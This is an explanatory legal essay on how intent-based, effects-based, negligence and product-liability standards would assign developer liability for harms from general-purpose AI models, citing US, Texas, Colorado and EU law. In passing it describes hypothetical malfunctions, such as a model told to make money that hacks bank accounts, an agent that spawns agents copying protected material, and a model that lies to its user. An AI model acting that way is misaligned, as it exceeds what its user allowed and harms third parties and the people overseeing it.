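# Intent-based and effects-based legal standards for harms from general-purpose AI models

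## What separates an intent-based standard from an effects-based one?

Intent-based and effects-based standards are legal rules for deciding when an AI developer is liable for harm involving its model. An intent-based standard imposes liability only if the developer had a specified mental state, such as purpose, knowledge or recklessness. An effects-based standard imposes liability because of the harm or some property of the model, regardless of what the developer intended or knew. Negligence, the failure to take the care a reasonable person would take, falls between the two and is the basis of most accident law.

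The choice matters a great deal for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can do many kinds of task and which companies can build into many products. Such a model is dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. For example, the skill that helps a hospital's engineers find a security flaw also helps someone who wants to extort the hospital. Developers therefore run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, including dangerous things such as aiding a cyberattack. The records of these tests are evidence in court of what the developer knew.

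Harm from a model can come from misuse, where a person uses the model for a harmful end, or from malfunction, where the model behaves as neither its developer nor its user wanted. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example of each. In the misuse case, a company releases a model without checking how people might abuse it, and a bad actor uses it to build a destructive computer worm. In the malfunction case, a user tells a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. The paper also describes a case of carelessness in the laboratory, where researchers prompt a model to write a worm and the worm escapes the test environment. A prosecutor who needs to show a guilty mind will find the attacker's in the misuse case, though perhaps not the developer's, and may find none in the malfunction case.

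### The ladder of mental states

The *Model Penal Code*, a template for state criminal statutes that the American Law Institute adopted in 1962, grades blame by what the offender wanted, knew or should have known:

- **Purpose.** Causing the result is the person's conscious object.
- **Knowledge.** The person is aware that the result is "practically certain" to follow. Where the law cares about an existing circumstance and not a result, awareness that the circumstance exists is enough.
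- **Recklessness.** The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk.
- **Negligence.** The person should be aware of such a risk but is not.

Below all of these comes strict liability: liability for harm caused, even by someone who took all reasonable care.

Proof of a more culpable mental state satisfies any rule that requires a less culpable one, so a recklessness statute also covers a developer who wanted the harm. If a criminal statute names no mental state, the Code supplies recklessness as the minimum. Prosecutors must also prove the mental state separately for each element of the offense, and this rule matters most for AI. A developer with the test results knows that its model can write ransomware, which is a circumstance, but hardly any developer is practically certain that a particular hospital will lose its computers, which is a result. The Code does treat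 awareness of a high probability that a fact exists as knowledge of that fact, unless the person actually believes otherwise. This allows courts to punish willful blindness, the deliberate avoidance of confirmation.

Negligence fits awkwardly on this ladder because it describes conduct more than a state of mind. Tort law, the part of civil law under which injured people sue for compensation, relies on it heavily. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, explains that the test is objective, so everyone who builds models, from the unpaid hobbyist to the paid expert, has to know what a reasonably prudent modeler would know, and ignorance of a common technique is no excuse. Following common industry practice may not be enough if the whole industry lags behind acceptable precautions, but nobody has to apply cutting-edge research that practitioners haven't yet adopted.

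Negligence requires a harmful outcome, as a strict rule does, and it also requires fault, but not a guilty mind. In Choi's example, a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a traffic ticket, but no one can sue. What the developer actually believed is almost irrelevant, though the Code judges a person's failure to notice a risk against the circumstances that person knew, so more may be expected of a developer that knows more. Criminal law also requires the lapse to be gross, while an ordinary lapse is enough for a civil suit.

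There are two kinds of effects-based rules. Some attach liability to harm that has occurred, as strict liability in tort does and the law of defective products does in part. Others attach duties to a technical property of the model, such as the amount of computing power used to train it, and apply before anyone is hurt. Choi cites the European Union's AI Act as an example of the second kind and dislikes the approach because focusing on the technology lets the engineers who design and test it dissociate themselves from the harm.

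That objection has merit, but a property-based rule avoids a problem of proof. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that if a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. A regulator checking a compute threshold does not have to trace the harm to a particular model. The rule is cruder, though, because it burdens harmless models above the threshold and misses dangerous ones below it.

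### Who brings the case, and what the defendant pays

The mental state that matters depends on the kind of proceeding. Intent-based standards dominate in criminal cases, where the state prosecutes, must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and can ask for prison. A criminal law casebook on H2O, an open platform for legal textbooks, describes a hostility to strict liability throughout the Model Penal Code. The Code makes exceptions for minor violations and for statutes outside it whose drafters plainly meant to impose absolute liability.

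In a civil case, the injured person sues and has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. A plaintiff who wins receives compensatory damages, which cover the loss, and courts can add punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. A plaintiff may therefore win compensation by proving negligence but still have to prove something about the developer's state of mind to get punitive damages. Neither kind works well for very large harms, since a company cannot pay more than it has. Van der Merwe and colleagues give this as one reason to prefer regulation to lawsuits, if forced to choose.

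An agency or an attorney general enforces regulatory liability and can seek fines or an order to stop, often without waiting for someone to be harmed. The required mental state varies with how the legislature worded each rule.

### One attack on a hospital, four developers

Suppose a stranger uses a general-purpose model to shut down a hospital's computers, and patients are harmed. The model could have come from any of four developers. Developer A wanted the attack and the harm. Developer B had test results showing that the model could carry out such an attack. Developer C never tested the model. Developer D tested it carefully and found no evidence that it could do this. The example assumes that the court accepts the model's release as a legal cause of the harm, which is a large assumption when someone else chose to attack.

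| | Purpose required | Knowledge required | Recklessness required | Negligence required | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** wanted the attack | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| **B** had test results | Not liable | Liable only if knowing of the capability is enough | Liable if the risk was unjustifiable | Liable if its safeguards fell short of reasonable care | Liable |
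| **C** never tested | Not liable | Not liable, unless it thought the capability highly probable | Liable only if it was aware of the risk | Liable if a reasonable developer would have tested and acted on the result | Liable |
| **D** tested and found nothing | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable | Liable |

Developer B is the hard case under a knowledge rule, because its test results prove that it knew about a capability but not that it was practically certain anyone would attack a hospital. A statute that punishes knowingly releasing a model with a dangerous capability would cover B, but one that punishes knowingly causing the attack would not. Under a recklessness rule, B can no longer claim that it was unaware of the risk. It can still argue that the risk was justified, for instance because it added strong safeguards before release and the model did a lot of good elsewhere.

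In a negligence suit against developer C, the dispute is over what other developers do. Courts treat a failure to follow industry best practice as strong evidence of negligence, and van der Merwe and colleagues noted in 2024 that several companies had already begun to evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities. C can also contest causation. If a competent test would have missed the capability anyway, skipping the test did not cause the harm.

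Developer D took reasonable care, so the victims can recover from D only under strict liability, and only for certain kinds of loss. Bodily injury to patients qualifies, but lost revenue alone often does not because, as Choi explains, courts tend to dismiss claims for purely economic loss.

A rule based on knowledge favors C over B, even though B investigated and C did not. Negligence narrows that gap because C is judged on what it should have found out, and strict liability eliminates it. A compute threshold treats all four developers alike if they trained their models with the same computing power. It applies months before the attack, when nobody can yet tell A's motives from D's.

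### How Texas, Colorado and the European Union chose

Lawmakers have already had to choose among these standards, most visibly for discrimination. If a hiring model rejects older applicants at twice the rate of younger ones, and nobody intended it to, lawyers call this disparate impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice harms one group more than others.

Texas's AI statute, House Bill 149, codified in the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) and in force since January 1, 2026, forbids developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected class. Under the statute, disparate impact alone is not enough to show such intent. Only the attorney general can enforce the main prohibitions in court, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation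 and from $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one.

AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2024), an entry in a database of AI legislation, summarizes a December 2024 bill that would have required developers to prevent algorithmic discrimination. One draft of the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* defined such discrimination in terms of unlawful "differential treatment or impact", which is effects-based wording. The enacted law's prohibitions instead depend on intent, but it still contains a presumption that defendants used reasonable care. That presumption is odd beside intent-based prohibitions and may be left over from an earlier draft.

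House Bill 149 would do little about the harm to the hospital. It prohibits developing or deploying a system in a manner that "intentionally aims" to incite or encourage someone to harm another person or commit a crime. Developers B, C and D had no such aim. Even A might escape liability if its model only helped an attacker who needed no encouragement. The bill also protects a defendant when another person uses its system in a prohibited way, or when the defendant discovers its own violation through testing, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

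Colorado adopted an effects-based approach and later abandoned it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined algorithmic discrimination as any condition in which use of an AI system "results in" unlawful differential treatment or impact. The lopsided hiring model could fit that definition regardless of anyone's intent. However, developers only had to use reasonable care against "known or reasonably foreseeable" risks, so their responsibility depended on negligence. The duty covered only risks from a system's intended and contracted uses, so it would not have covered misuse by a stranger. The act also exempted chatbots with a suitable acceptable-use policy, unless they played a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans or housing.

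None of this took effect. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, which repealed and replaced the 2024 act. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) lists the duty of care among the provisions removed. The new statute also drops the term "algorithmic discrimination." Elon Musk's company xAI had sued to block the original law, and CFO Dive, a trade publication, reported its complaint that the term was unconstitutionally vague.

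The Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), describes a law about documentation, notices to consumers and human review. The law's duties begin on January 1, 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May that the xAI suit could delay them. People can still sue over discrimination under older statutes. In those suits, courts will divide liability by relative fault, and a developer will be liable only if the customer used the system for its intended purpose, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*.

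Article 5 of the EU AI Act uses both standards in its first two bans, which concern manipulating people and exploiting the vulnerable. In the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, the bans cover AI systems "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting a person's behavior. Either the objective or the effect is enough, provided that significant harm follows or is reasonably likely. Fines reach 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

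The European Commission's February 2025 *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* confirm that intent is not necessary. The ban on manipulation can apply even if no human intended the manipulation, such as when a system picks up manipulative techniques from its training data or learns them because human raters approved of them. But incidental manipulation falls outside the ban if the provider (the Act's term for the developer or seller) took appropriate measures against likely serious harm. In practice, the "effect" half of the phrase therefore seems to work more like negligence than strict liability. The law firm Freshfields observes that even this standard may be hard to meet for providers of general-purpose systems, who often cannot see how their customers use them.

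Texas's House Bill 149 prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes. The developer of a general-purpose image model will nearly always have other aims, so the ban seems unlikely to apply to one. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added prohibitions on similar material to Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which apply from December 2, 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A provider violates them if it intended its system to make such material, or if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks adequate safeguards, judged against the state of the art. A business that uses the system violates them only if it does so for the purpose of making the material, so accidental output does not count.

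## When is the supplier of a general-purpose tool responsible for what others do with it?

The stranger who attacks the hospital is liable under every standard, but attackers are often anonymous, abroad or unable to pay, so the patients' lawyers will try to hold the developer liable. One way to do this is through secondary liability, which holds a person liable for helping or inducing someone else's wrong. It is mostly intent-based, and since 2023 the US Supreme Court has made it harder to use against companies that supply the same product or service to everyone.

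### Someone else's wrong, help, and a guilty mind

American courts often start from *Halberstam v. Welch*, which a federal appeals court in Washington decided in 1983. A burglar named Bernard Welch killed a doctor during a break-in. Linda Hamilton, who lived with Welch, was not there, but she had kept the accounts and typed the letters for his trade in stolen goods. The court held her liable for the death. Justia's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) reproduces a Supreme Court summary that divides the *Halberstam* test into three steps:

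1. Someone else commits a wrongful act that causes an injury.
2. The defendant, at the time of helping, is generally aware of playing a role in illegal or wrongful activity.
3. The defendant knowingly and substantially assists the wrong.

Courts consider six factors when deciding whether the assistance was substantial: the nature of the act, the amount of help, whether the defendant was present, the defendant's relation to the wrongdoer, the defendant's state of mind, and how long the help lasted. They also weigh knowledge and assistance together, so a plaintiff with weak proof of one needs strong proof of the other.

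In English criminal law, an accessory must intend to assist or encourage the crime, but when that intent is clear, very little help can be enough. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) cites an appeal ruling that a few words can be sufficient encouragement. If a man announces that he is going to kill someone's wife and the husband answers "oh goody," the husband has done enough. The developer of a general-purpose model usually does not want an attack to succeed, even though its model may have given the attacker a great deal of help.

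When an AI agent causes harm, there may be no wrongdoer for the developer to have helped. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches other agents that copy protected material on a huge scale. Nobody can sue the agents, and the user's request was innocent.

### Knowing about some customers and knowing about this one

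A supplier has general knowledge when it knows that some of its users misuse the tool, but not which ones. A developer with a hundred million users, for example, knows that some of them are trying to commit fraud. Specific knowledge concerns a particular customer or transaction, such as an account whose owner has asked for ransomware to use against a named hospital.

The Supreme Court's standard example of a supplier who knew about a particular customer's lawbreaking is *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943). Justice Elena Kagan retold it in a 2025 opinion, excerpted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025). A mail-order pharmacy sold morphine to John Tate, a small-town doctor who distributed it illegally. The average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. Tate bought 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain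 tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. The pharmacy gave him special discounts on his biggest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, even though the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it. The Court upheld the pharmacy's conviction.

There are good reasons to treat knowing that a particular customer will misuse a product differently from knowing that some customers will. Everyone who sells a popular and useful product knows that some buyers will misuse it. If that were enough for liability, carmakers would be accomplices when robbers escaped in their cars, and a rule nominally about intent would operate much like strict liability. A supplier that knows which customer is the problem can also turn that customer away. If it knows only that some misuse will occur, it can be sure of preventing it only by withdrawing the product from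 everyone.

Suppliers and victims usually fight over partial measures between those two options, such as filters and identity checks. Kagan's opinion favors the supplier. Under it, a company that merely knows that some bad actors take advantage of its products is not aiding and abetting them, even if it could adopt measures to reduce their crimes.

### From the Betamax to Cox

In *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), film studios sued the maker of the Betamax, a home video recorder, because Betamax owners taped copyrighted television programs. Sony knew in general terms that some buyers would infringe. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement, copyright's main form of secondary liability, if the equipment is capable of substantial noninfringing uses. The Court borrowed this rule from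 patent law, which protects sellers of ordinary commercial goods that buyers might use to infringe. The Betamax met the test because taping a program to watch it later was a lawful use. The Court did not say what share of uses must be lawful to count as substantial. It noted that Sony's contact with its customers ended at the sale.

**Grokster (2005).** Grokster and StreamCast gave away software that let people copy files directly from each other's computers. A study commissioned by the film studios found that nearly 90% of the files available on one such network were copyrighted. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied *Sony* and ruled for the software companies. In *MGM Studios, Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.*, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed because, as the Congressional Research Service explains, the lower court had misapplied *Sony*. The Supreme Court also added a rule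 against inducement, which makes a company liable if it distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright," as shown by its statements or other affirmative steps.

Both companies had tried to attract former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that the courts had shut down. They sold advertising, so heavier use brought in more money. Neither had tried to filter out copyrighted files, but the Court said that the lack of filters would not have been enough to make them liable without other evidence of intent. According to the headnotes that SCOTUSblog (2009) reproduces, knowledge of actual infringement is not enough either, nor are ordinary acts such as technical support and product updates.

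*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from a 2017 attack in which a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a federal statute that makes people liable for aiding and abetting an act of international terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance." The family alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS was recruiting and raising money on their platforms, and that recommendation algorithms had spread its content.

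The Court ruled unanimously for the companies. It accepted that ISIS had committed a wrong and that the companies knew they were playing some role in its enterprise, which satisfied the first two steps of *Halberstam*. The third step was not satisfied, because the companies had treated ISIS like their other users, their algorithms worked the same way whatever the content, and the family did not allege that the gunman had used the platforms to plan the attack. The family alleged more specifically that Google had reviewed and approved ISIS videos for a revenue-sharing program, but their complaint gave no details of the amount of money, the number of accounts or what the videos contained.

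**Smith & Wesson v. Mexico (2025).** Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers and a distributor over weapons that ended up with drug cartels. A federal statute protects the gun industry from most suits over criminal misuse of its products, with an exception for companies that knowingly violate laws on selling or marketing guns. Mexico invoked the exception, alleging that the manufacturers aided and abetted illegal sales by rogue dealers. A federal appeals court let some of the claims go forward (Just Security, *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity*), but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed.

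Kagan had little doubt that illegal sales took place and that the manufacturers knew it. But Mexico named no particular illegal sale or dealer, and the manufacturers sold only to independent distributors. A plaintiff who makes such a general accusation must show assistance that was "pervasive, systemic, and culpable." Kagan also doubted whether selling to known rogue dealers on the same terms as everyone else could ever be aiding and abetting without something more, so even specific knowledge may not be enough. Mexico also complained that the manufacturers had not designed serial numbers that criminals could not remove. Federal law did not require such a design, and the Court held that failing to adopt it could not show that the manufacturers had joined in the crimes.

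In *Cox v. Sony*, record companies sued Cox Communications, an internet provider, because it kept serving many subscribers who repeatedly infringed copyrights. The companies had sent Cox more than 160,000 notices in about two years, each linking an infringement to a subscriber's internet address. A jury awarded them $1 billion, but the Supreme Court ruled for Cox on March 25, 2026. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a company is not liable for "merely providing a service to the general public" while knowing that some people will use it to infringe (quoted in Kirkland & Ellis, 2026).

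The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that contributory infringement now requires intent. A plaintiff can prove intent only by showing that the company induced the infringement or provided a service tailored to it. Cox had done neither, because, as the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* explains, internet access has substantial lawful uses. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, observes that the majority seemingly rejected the older test of knowledge plus material contribution. The notices were powerful evidence under that test, but they prove only knowledge, which is not enough under the new one.

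*Cox* left in place copyright's other form of secondary liability, vicarious liability, which does not require knowledge of the infringement. It applies to a company that can supervise the infringement and profits directly from it. The appeals court had already rejected the vicarious liability claim against Cox because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whether or not they infringed.

### Hosted models and open-weight models

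A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls, and users send it requests over the internet. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it themselves. The five tests affect the two kinds of model differently, mainly because the developer of a hosted model can see what its customers ask for and can cut them off. The three copyright decisions apply directly only when a user infringes copyright, so they apply to a cyberattack only by analogy.

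| Test | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| *Sony*: substantial lawful uses | Passes easily, although the developer, unlike Sony, keeps dealing with the customer | Passes easily, and contact may end at the download |
| *Grokster*: promoting the unlawful use | Liable if advertising or internal messages show that the developer wanted the misuse | The same, including for promotional text published with the weights |
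| *Taamneh*: knowing and substantial help with this wrong | Serving the attacker like everyone else is not enough, but special treatment could be | Hard to prove when the developer has never heard of the attacker |
| *Smith & Wesson*: taking part in identified crimes, or pervasive and culpable help | Usage records may identify the offender, but the developer must also do something to promote the crime | The developer rarely knows who downloaded the model, and safeguards that users can remove resemble removable serial numbers |
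| *Cox*: inducing, or tailoring the service | Not liable merely for keeping a customer known to infringe | Not liable for a general-purpose release, but possibly for a version adapted to infringement |

WormGPT, a chatbot that the security firm SlashNext described in 2023, is an example of a tailored service. Its seller advertised it to criminals on a hacking forum and had reportedly built it on GPT-J, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. The seller promoted crime and adapted the product for it, whereas EleutherAI had only published a general-purpose model two years earlier. None of the five decisions supports holding EleutherAI responsible.

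Some developers of hosted models relax safeguards for vetted customers, such as security researchers. If one of those customers turns out to be a criminal, a plaintiff can point to the special treatment that was missing in *Taamneh*. The developer will answer that it meant to help someone defend against attacks, which is a strong defense under the case law so far.

The best argument for treating AI developers more harshly than Twitter is that a model does more than carry other people's messages. In *Taamneh* the Court stressed that the platforms did little or no screening before users posted and that the case was mostly about a failure to act. The developer of a hosted model trains it, decides which requests it should refuse, and runs the computers that generate the ransomware. A court could reasonably call that affirmative conduct. The plaintiff would still have to prove a culpable state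 of mind, and automatically answering a stranger's request is weak evidence of one.

Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability* lists generative AI services among the businesses that *Cox* may affect. Mukherjee and Chang, writing three weeks before the decision, predicted that developers would invoke *Sony* and describe their systems as general-purpose tools. *Cox* gives them a stronger defense because it involved a company that kept serving its customers, unlike the seller in *Sony*, which lost contact with its buyers.

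### Criminal law on tools and instructions

Criminal statutes on dangerous information also distinguish between supplying the public and supplying a particular person. Section 842(p) of Title 18 of the United States Code covers teaching people to make or use explosives, destructive devices and weapons of mass destruction, or distributing information about it. Doing so is a crime if the person intends that someone use the information for a federal crime of violence. Without that intent, it is still a crime if the person gives the information to someone they know intends to use it for such a crime. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

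A developer that publishes a model able to explain bomb-making commits neither offense if it knows only that some users are dangerous. The second offense is a greater concern for hosted models. If an employee reads a conversation in which a user describes a planned bombing, and the company keeps answering the user's questions about detonators, prosecutors could start to build a case. It is much less clear that the company "knows" about the plan if an automated filter has flagged the conversation but no person has read it.

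For hacking tools, the main international rule is Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty on cybercrime to which the United States is a party. It requires parties to criminalize making, selling or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for certain computer crimes. Besides showing that the program meets this test, the prosecution must prove that the supplier acted intentionally and without right, and intended that someone use the program for one of those crimes. The article expressly excludes tools for authorized testing or protection of computer systems.

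According to the treaty's explanatory report, the drafters considered covering only devices made exclusively for crime, but thought prosecutors would find that almost impossible to prove. They also rejected covering every device that can be used for crime and letting intent alone determine liability. They compromised on the word "primarily", which they expected would usually exclude dual-use devices. On that reading, a general-purpose model falls outside the article, but a version retrained to write malware may fall within it.

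Countries can go further than the treaty. In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act makes it an offense to supply an article "believing that it is likely to be used" in a computer crime, so a supplier who doesn't want the crime can still be guilty. Under official guidance, British prosecutors should consider whether the article is widely used for legitimate purposes and sold through legitimate channels. That gives the developer of a mainstream model a good deal of protection, but it comes more from prosecutors' discretion than from the statute.

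### Why free-speech law often requires a guilty mind

A model mostly produces text, and the First Amendment to the US Constitution often requires the government to prove a culpable mental state before punishing people for words. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that made it a crime for a bookseller to keep an obscene book in the shop, even if the seller did not know what was in it. The Court reasoned that booksellers facing strict liability would stock only what they had read, so the public would lose access to lawful books as well as obscene ones. It did not decide which mental state the law had to require.

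In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that to punish someone for threats, a state must prove he was at least reckless about whether people would take his messages as threats of violence. Billy Counterman had sent a singer hundreds of Facebook messages, many of them frightening, and Colorado had convicted him without proving that he understood how they would come across. The Court was concerned that under a purely objective test, people who are unsure how others will interpret their words may say nothing. Incitement has a stricter standard than recklessness and requires intent to produce imminent lawless action.

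Neither case is about instructions, the kind of speech most relevant to models, but two appeals court decisions about books come closer. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), relatives of the victims sued the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for murderers, after a contract killer followed it to kill a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse. To get a ruling on the First Amendment, the publisher conceded for the purposes of its motion that it had intended criminals to use the book and that the book had assisted this killer. The court held that the First Amendment did not protect the publisher from a civil claim for aiding and abetting murder, and the publisher later settled.

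In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms to eat, and both became so ill that they needed liver transplants. The court ruled for the publisher, which had not written the book. It held that product liability law did not cover the ideas in a book and that the publisher had no duty to check whether the contents were accurate.

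Both books contributed to terrible injuries, so the harm does not explain the different results. The claim against the *Hit Man* publisher rested on its intent, and the *Rice* court warned that the First Amendment may sometimes bar liability based only on foreseeability or on knowledge that readers could misuse information. Putnam, which published the mushroom guide, had no bad intent, and its readers only wanted to find mushrooms they could eat. A developer whose chatbot gives a poisoner accurate instructions is somewhere between the two publishers. It did not want the poisoning, but unlike Putnam, it may have test results showing that its product can help poisoners.

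Developers can use these precedents only if a model's output counts as speech, and courts have decided little on that question. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech, but she allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

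The same month as the *Garcia* ruling, a Georgia state court applied ordinary defamation law in *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement. The court did not need to decide whether a chatbot's output is speech. Defamation law requires fault, and the court ruled for OpenAI partly because the host could not show even negligence.

For open-weight models, the closest precedents concern source code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that the government can still regulate what code does. The argument for protection looks weaker for a model's weights, which are billions of numbers that programmers can't read to understand someone's ideas.

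### The useful tool and the indifferent developer

One argument for requiring intent is that some tools might not exist without that requirement. EFF's *Sony Corp. of Am. v. Universal City Studios, Inc*, from a group that campaigns for digital rights, credits the *Sony* rule with protecting the makers of photocopiers, personal computers, routers, CD burners and the iPod from copyright suits. Requiring intent also protects people outside technology companies. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *The Twitter decision is about more than the internet* points to the Court's concern that too broad a rule could make a postal worker liable for delivering a package of contraband, or a bystander liable for failing to report a crime they saw.

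Another argument is that legislatures, rather than courts, should make safety rules. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, concurring in *Smith & Wesson*, objected that Mexico was asking courts to restrict industry practices that legislatures had declined to prohibit. A jury deciding whether one developer was an accomplice is poorly placed to set the standard for every developer's filters.

The argument against this standard is that it does nothing about indifference. Suppose two companies offer equally capable hosted models. One employs a large team to find and ban criminals, and the other has no such team. If neither promotes crime or gives criminals special treatment, neither is an accomplice, no matter how many hospitals the second company's customers attack. The second company also has a small advantage in court, because it has collected less evidence about particular customers.

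Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who agreed with the result in *Cox* but not the majority's reasoning, raised a similar concern. As Haug Partners' *Internet Service Providers Need Not Face the Music for Consumer Piracy* describes it, providers can now escape liability without making any effort to police their subscribers. The objection is particularly strong in copyright because Congress had created a safe harbor, which protects providers from liability if they meet conditions such as having a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. A provider that isn't liable anyway has much less reason to meet those conditions.

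Legislatures could respond by imposing a duty to act. In *Taamneh*, the Court said that the plaintiffs had identified no duty requiring platforms to remove customers who used them for illicit ends, and that even such a duty would not have made the platforms' distant inaction aiding and abetting. A law requiring developers to cut off known criminals would therefore need its own penalties.

Victims can also sue over the developer's own conduct. The Volokh Conspiracy notes that Mexico relied on aiding and abetting because the statute protecting gun companies ruled out a claim for negligence alone. That statute does not cover AI models. The hospital's patients can argue that the developer was careless or that its model was a defective product, and neither claim requires them to prove that the developer wanted anyone to attack.

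## How does product liability treat harms that nobody intended?

Product liability is the part of tort law that makes manufacturers and sellers pay when their defective products injure people. The plaintiff has to prove that the product was defective but not that anyone intended harm, so a claim can succeed when a model malfunctions by accident. American courts call this liability "strict", but the name is misleading for AI models, because in most of the likely cases a court would decide whether the model was defective by asking whether its developer could reasonably have made it safer.

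### From fault to defect

In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a bottle exploded in the hand of Gladys Escola, a California waitress. She could not show what the bottler had done wrong, but the Supreme Court of California upheld her damages because the jury could infer negligence from the explosion itself. Justice Roger Traynor agreed that she should win, but thought the court should hold manufacturers liable for defects instead of stretching the idea of negligence. He reasoned that manufacturers can anticipate and guard against some hazards that the public cannot. They can also insure against injuries that could ruin a victim, and spread the cost among their customers. He also argued that someone who has never been inside the factory can hardly rebut the manufacturer's evidence that it was careful.

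That last argument fits AI developers well, since they hold the training data, the test results and most of the expertise.

Traynor's view became California law in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), where a power tool had thrown a piece of wood at a man's forehead. The American Law Institute then put a similar rule in Section 402A of its *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the common law that judges often follow. Under it, a business that sells a defective and unreasonably dangerous product is liable even if it "exercised all possible care." Most states adopted some version of the rule.

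It worked best for cases like Escola's, where a court could compare the bad bottle with the good ones. When the complaint is about the design, every unit is the same and the court needs another standard. The Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) therefore divides defects into three kinds:

- **Manufacturing defect.** The product departs from its intended design. The seller is liable even if it took all possible care.
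- **Design defect.** A reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe.
- **Failure to warn.** Reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and leaving them out made the product not reasonably safe.

Only the rule on manufacturing defects is fully strict, and it suits models least. Every customer of a hosted model uses the same weights, so there is rarely a defective copy to compare with the others. Several developers publish documents describing how their models should behave, and a plaintiff could argue that a model departs from its intended design when it lies to its user despite a document that forbids lying. The developer would answer that it released exactly the model it had trained and tested. If courts accepted the plaintiff's argument, many malfunctions would become manufacturing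 defects, and developers would have a reason to publish vaguer documents.

### Two tests for a bad design

Courts use two main tests for design defects. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, considering how much a safer design would have cost and how much less useful it would have made the product.

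In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the Supreme Court of California let plaintiffs use either the consumer expectations test or the risk-benefit test. Under the risk-benefit test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the same court limited the consumer expectations test to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. A jury can probably decide without an expert whether a chatbot should encourage a teenager to kill himself, but it needs one to decide whether a developer should have removed knowledge of malware from a model that security engineers also use.

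Lawyers for the patients injured in the attack on the hospital might propose an alternative design, such as a filter that blocks requests for ransomware. The developer might reply that the filter would also block the hospital's own engineers, or that attackers would get around it within a week. The court would then weigh the burden of the precaution against the harm it would have prevented, as it would in a negligence case.

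A design-defect claim still differs from a negligence claim in some ways. The court judges the product rather than the developer's conduct, so having a large and hardworking safety team is no defense. Retailers and other sellers in the chain can also be liable. In California, the burden of proof can decide a close case. But the *Restatement (Third)* requires the risk to be foreseeable, so developer D, which tested its model carefully and found no dangerous capability, will often win a case that it would lose under pure strict liability.

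### Dangers that nobody could have known

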